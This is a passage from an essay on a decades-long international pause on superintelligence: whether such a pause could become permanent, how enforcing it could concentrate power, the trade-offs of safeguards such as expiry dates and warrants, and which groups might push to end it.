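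Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, thinks a very long stop is unlikely. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she compares worrying about one to refusing to let anyone put out a fire on your clothes in case you can never get warm again. She argues that if superintelligence is so valuable, people are unlikely to forget about it.

The history of AI investment supports her argument. Funding collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and returned when the technology improved. A slump would also make a pause easier to enforce, because companies would buy fewer chips and have less money for lobbying. But there was no treaty to keep investors from coming back after those earlier slumps, and the whaling ban shows that a law can outlast its original purpose.

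Bostrom suggests how a pause could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Leaders who are neither old nor ill might prefer to wait a few more decades, much as a swimmer who dreads cold water keeps putting off getting in. After those decades, new leaders of a similar age would prefer the same. Competition normally prevents this, since a company that pauses because it is ahead has to resume when a rival catches up. But nobody could catch up under a well-enforced worldwide ban, so Bostrom worries most about an international body with wide discretion over timing.

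### What enforcement does to power

In his March 2026 essay, Carlsmith worries most that restraint might concentrate power. He is fairly relaxed about regulation within one country. The US Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft without building aircraft itself, and an AI regulator could likewise tell several competing companies whether to stop or proceed.

This is harder between rival countries because there is no neutral regulator. If the US wanted permission to build a stronger model, inspectors would need to examine its methods, and American officials would fear that some of the inspectors worked for China. The two governments might share all their methods or run a single project, or one country might gain enough military power to impose the rules on everyone else. Any of these outcomes would put a dangerous technology in very few hands.

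A halt that allows no new models avoids some of this, because nobody has to approve them. But a long halt would also have to restrict research, which requires far more surveillance than counting chips. Carlsmith writes that monitoring thorough enough to rule out secret research "quickly becomes extremely scary in itself". *Would concentration of power be bad given offense dominant* adds that cheaper training makes enforcement more invasive and less effective. So governments would probably ask for more powers in the third decade than in the first.

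*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* warns that whoever controlled the world's supply of computing power could create a permanent authoritarian society. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), published by the research group fast.ai, warns of rules that leave the most powerful AI to those rich enough to train it or unscrupulous enough to steal it. That objection applies less to a complete halt, under which even rich companies would have to stop training, but it applies strongly to a pause that exempts armies. Bostrom warns that such exemptions could move AI from civilian to military hands, with less public oversight and a greater risk of a coup. MIRI's draft does not exempt armies, but it would subject their data centres to gentler inspections.

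Carlsmith also worries that democracies could lose ground to authoritarian states, which might use AI to achieve permanent military and economic dominance. This could happen if democracies restrained their own companies while authoritarian states carried on, or if an international agreement gave those states time to catch up. He thinks people concerned about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off. A lead of several months could easily disappear during a thirty-year pause, so the balance of power at the end would depend more on which countries had chips and could make new ones.

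MIRI replies that an unchecked race would concentrate power even more, because the winner could gain abilities that no other government or company could resist. This is a good answer if superintelligence is close and someone can control it. Carlsmith agrees that ordinary AI development could also concentrate power, and that even governments unconvinced about alignment might join a pause to stop a rival from gaining military supremacy. But he points out that power can become more concentrated during a pause, whereas alignment research is unlikely to go backwards. Even if a race would be worse, that does not justify giving enforcers more power than a pause needs.

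### Safeguards and what they cost

Carlsmith suggests limiting abuse by dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring them to publish what they do, and making their powers expire unless governments renew them. A treaty could also give inspectors a narrow mandate, for example by letting them count chips and check for forbidden training, but not keep people's messages or pass evidence of other crimes to the police. Courts could require a warrant before a search and hear complaints from companies and researchers.

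American surveillance law shows how these safeguards depend on one another, because an expiry date helped end one programme only after the public learned about it. The Patriot Act of 2001 gave investigators wider powers to demand business records, and Congress set that part of the law to expire after four years unless renewed. In 2006 a secret court let the government use it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Congress renewed the law in 2010 and 2011, before the public knew about the programme. Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed it in 2013. Two years later, with another expiry date approaching, an appeals court ruled the programme illegal and Congress ended it.

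The enforcers of an AI pause would have good reason to keep their methods secret, since a detailed account would help people evade it. They could still publish how many searches they made, how many chips they found and how often courts refused their requests, then release the details some years later.

Each safeguard also gives somebody a way to weaken the pause. A judge could block an urgent inspection, or two independent authorities could disagree while a covert project continued. Frequent renewal is particularly risky. If governments had a 90% chance of agreeing each time, a pause they had to renew every five years would have a 59% chance of lasting thirty years. Renewal every ten years would raise this to 81%, and renewal every two years would cut it to 23%.

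MIRI's draft would stay in force without renewal. Since the US and China must both agree to every change, either could stop the other from removing a power that officials had abused. If one of them attacked a suspected AI project, it would also sit on the Council that reviewed the attack.

Governments could reduce the conflict by renewing enforcement powers separately from the limits. The cap on training would stay until governments agreed to lift it, while the powers to monitor researchers or search private homes would expire every few years unless renewed. A parliament could then reject an intrusive power without legalising superintelligence in the same vote. The trade-off would remain, because the cap would eventually become ineffective if nobody monitored compliance with the research ban.

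### Who would want the pause to end

No one can know who would oppose a pause decades from now, but we can infer something from who would be losing out because of it.

In year five, the strongest pressure to end the pause would probably come from AI companies, their investors and the owners of data centres. They would be powerful because they would still have money, experts and recent memories of rapid progress, but their case would be fairly weak. In the earlier example, the risk would have fallen to 30%, and another year of waiting would cut it by about three percentage points. That is more than the 1.8 points people would lose by waiting a year at Bostrom's death rate.

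By year fifteen many of those companies would have closed or moved into other work. Older and sick people might become the main opponents, since they would have the least time left. Bostrom argues that poor people also have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain, so governments of poorer countries might oppose the pause too. Another year of waiting would now cut the risk by only one percentage point. That is less than the annual death rate Bostrom uses but more than the one Carlsmith uses, so people could reasonably disagree about whether to keep waiting.

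By year twenty-five of the pause, many voters would be too young to remember why it began. If the rules covered gaming computers by then, ordinary owners would resent them too. Another year of waiting would cut the risk by less than half a percentage point. At either death rate, that would be too small a gain to justify the wait for people alive at the time, though it would still benefit humanity as a whole. Inspectors who had spent their careers enforcing the pause and workers whose jobs it protected would probably want to keep it. If alignment research had stalled and the risk had hardly fallen, opponents would say that waiting had failed, while supporters would say that superintelligence was still too dangerous to build.
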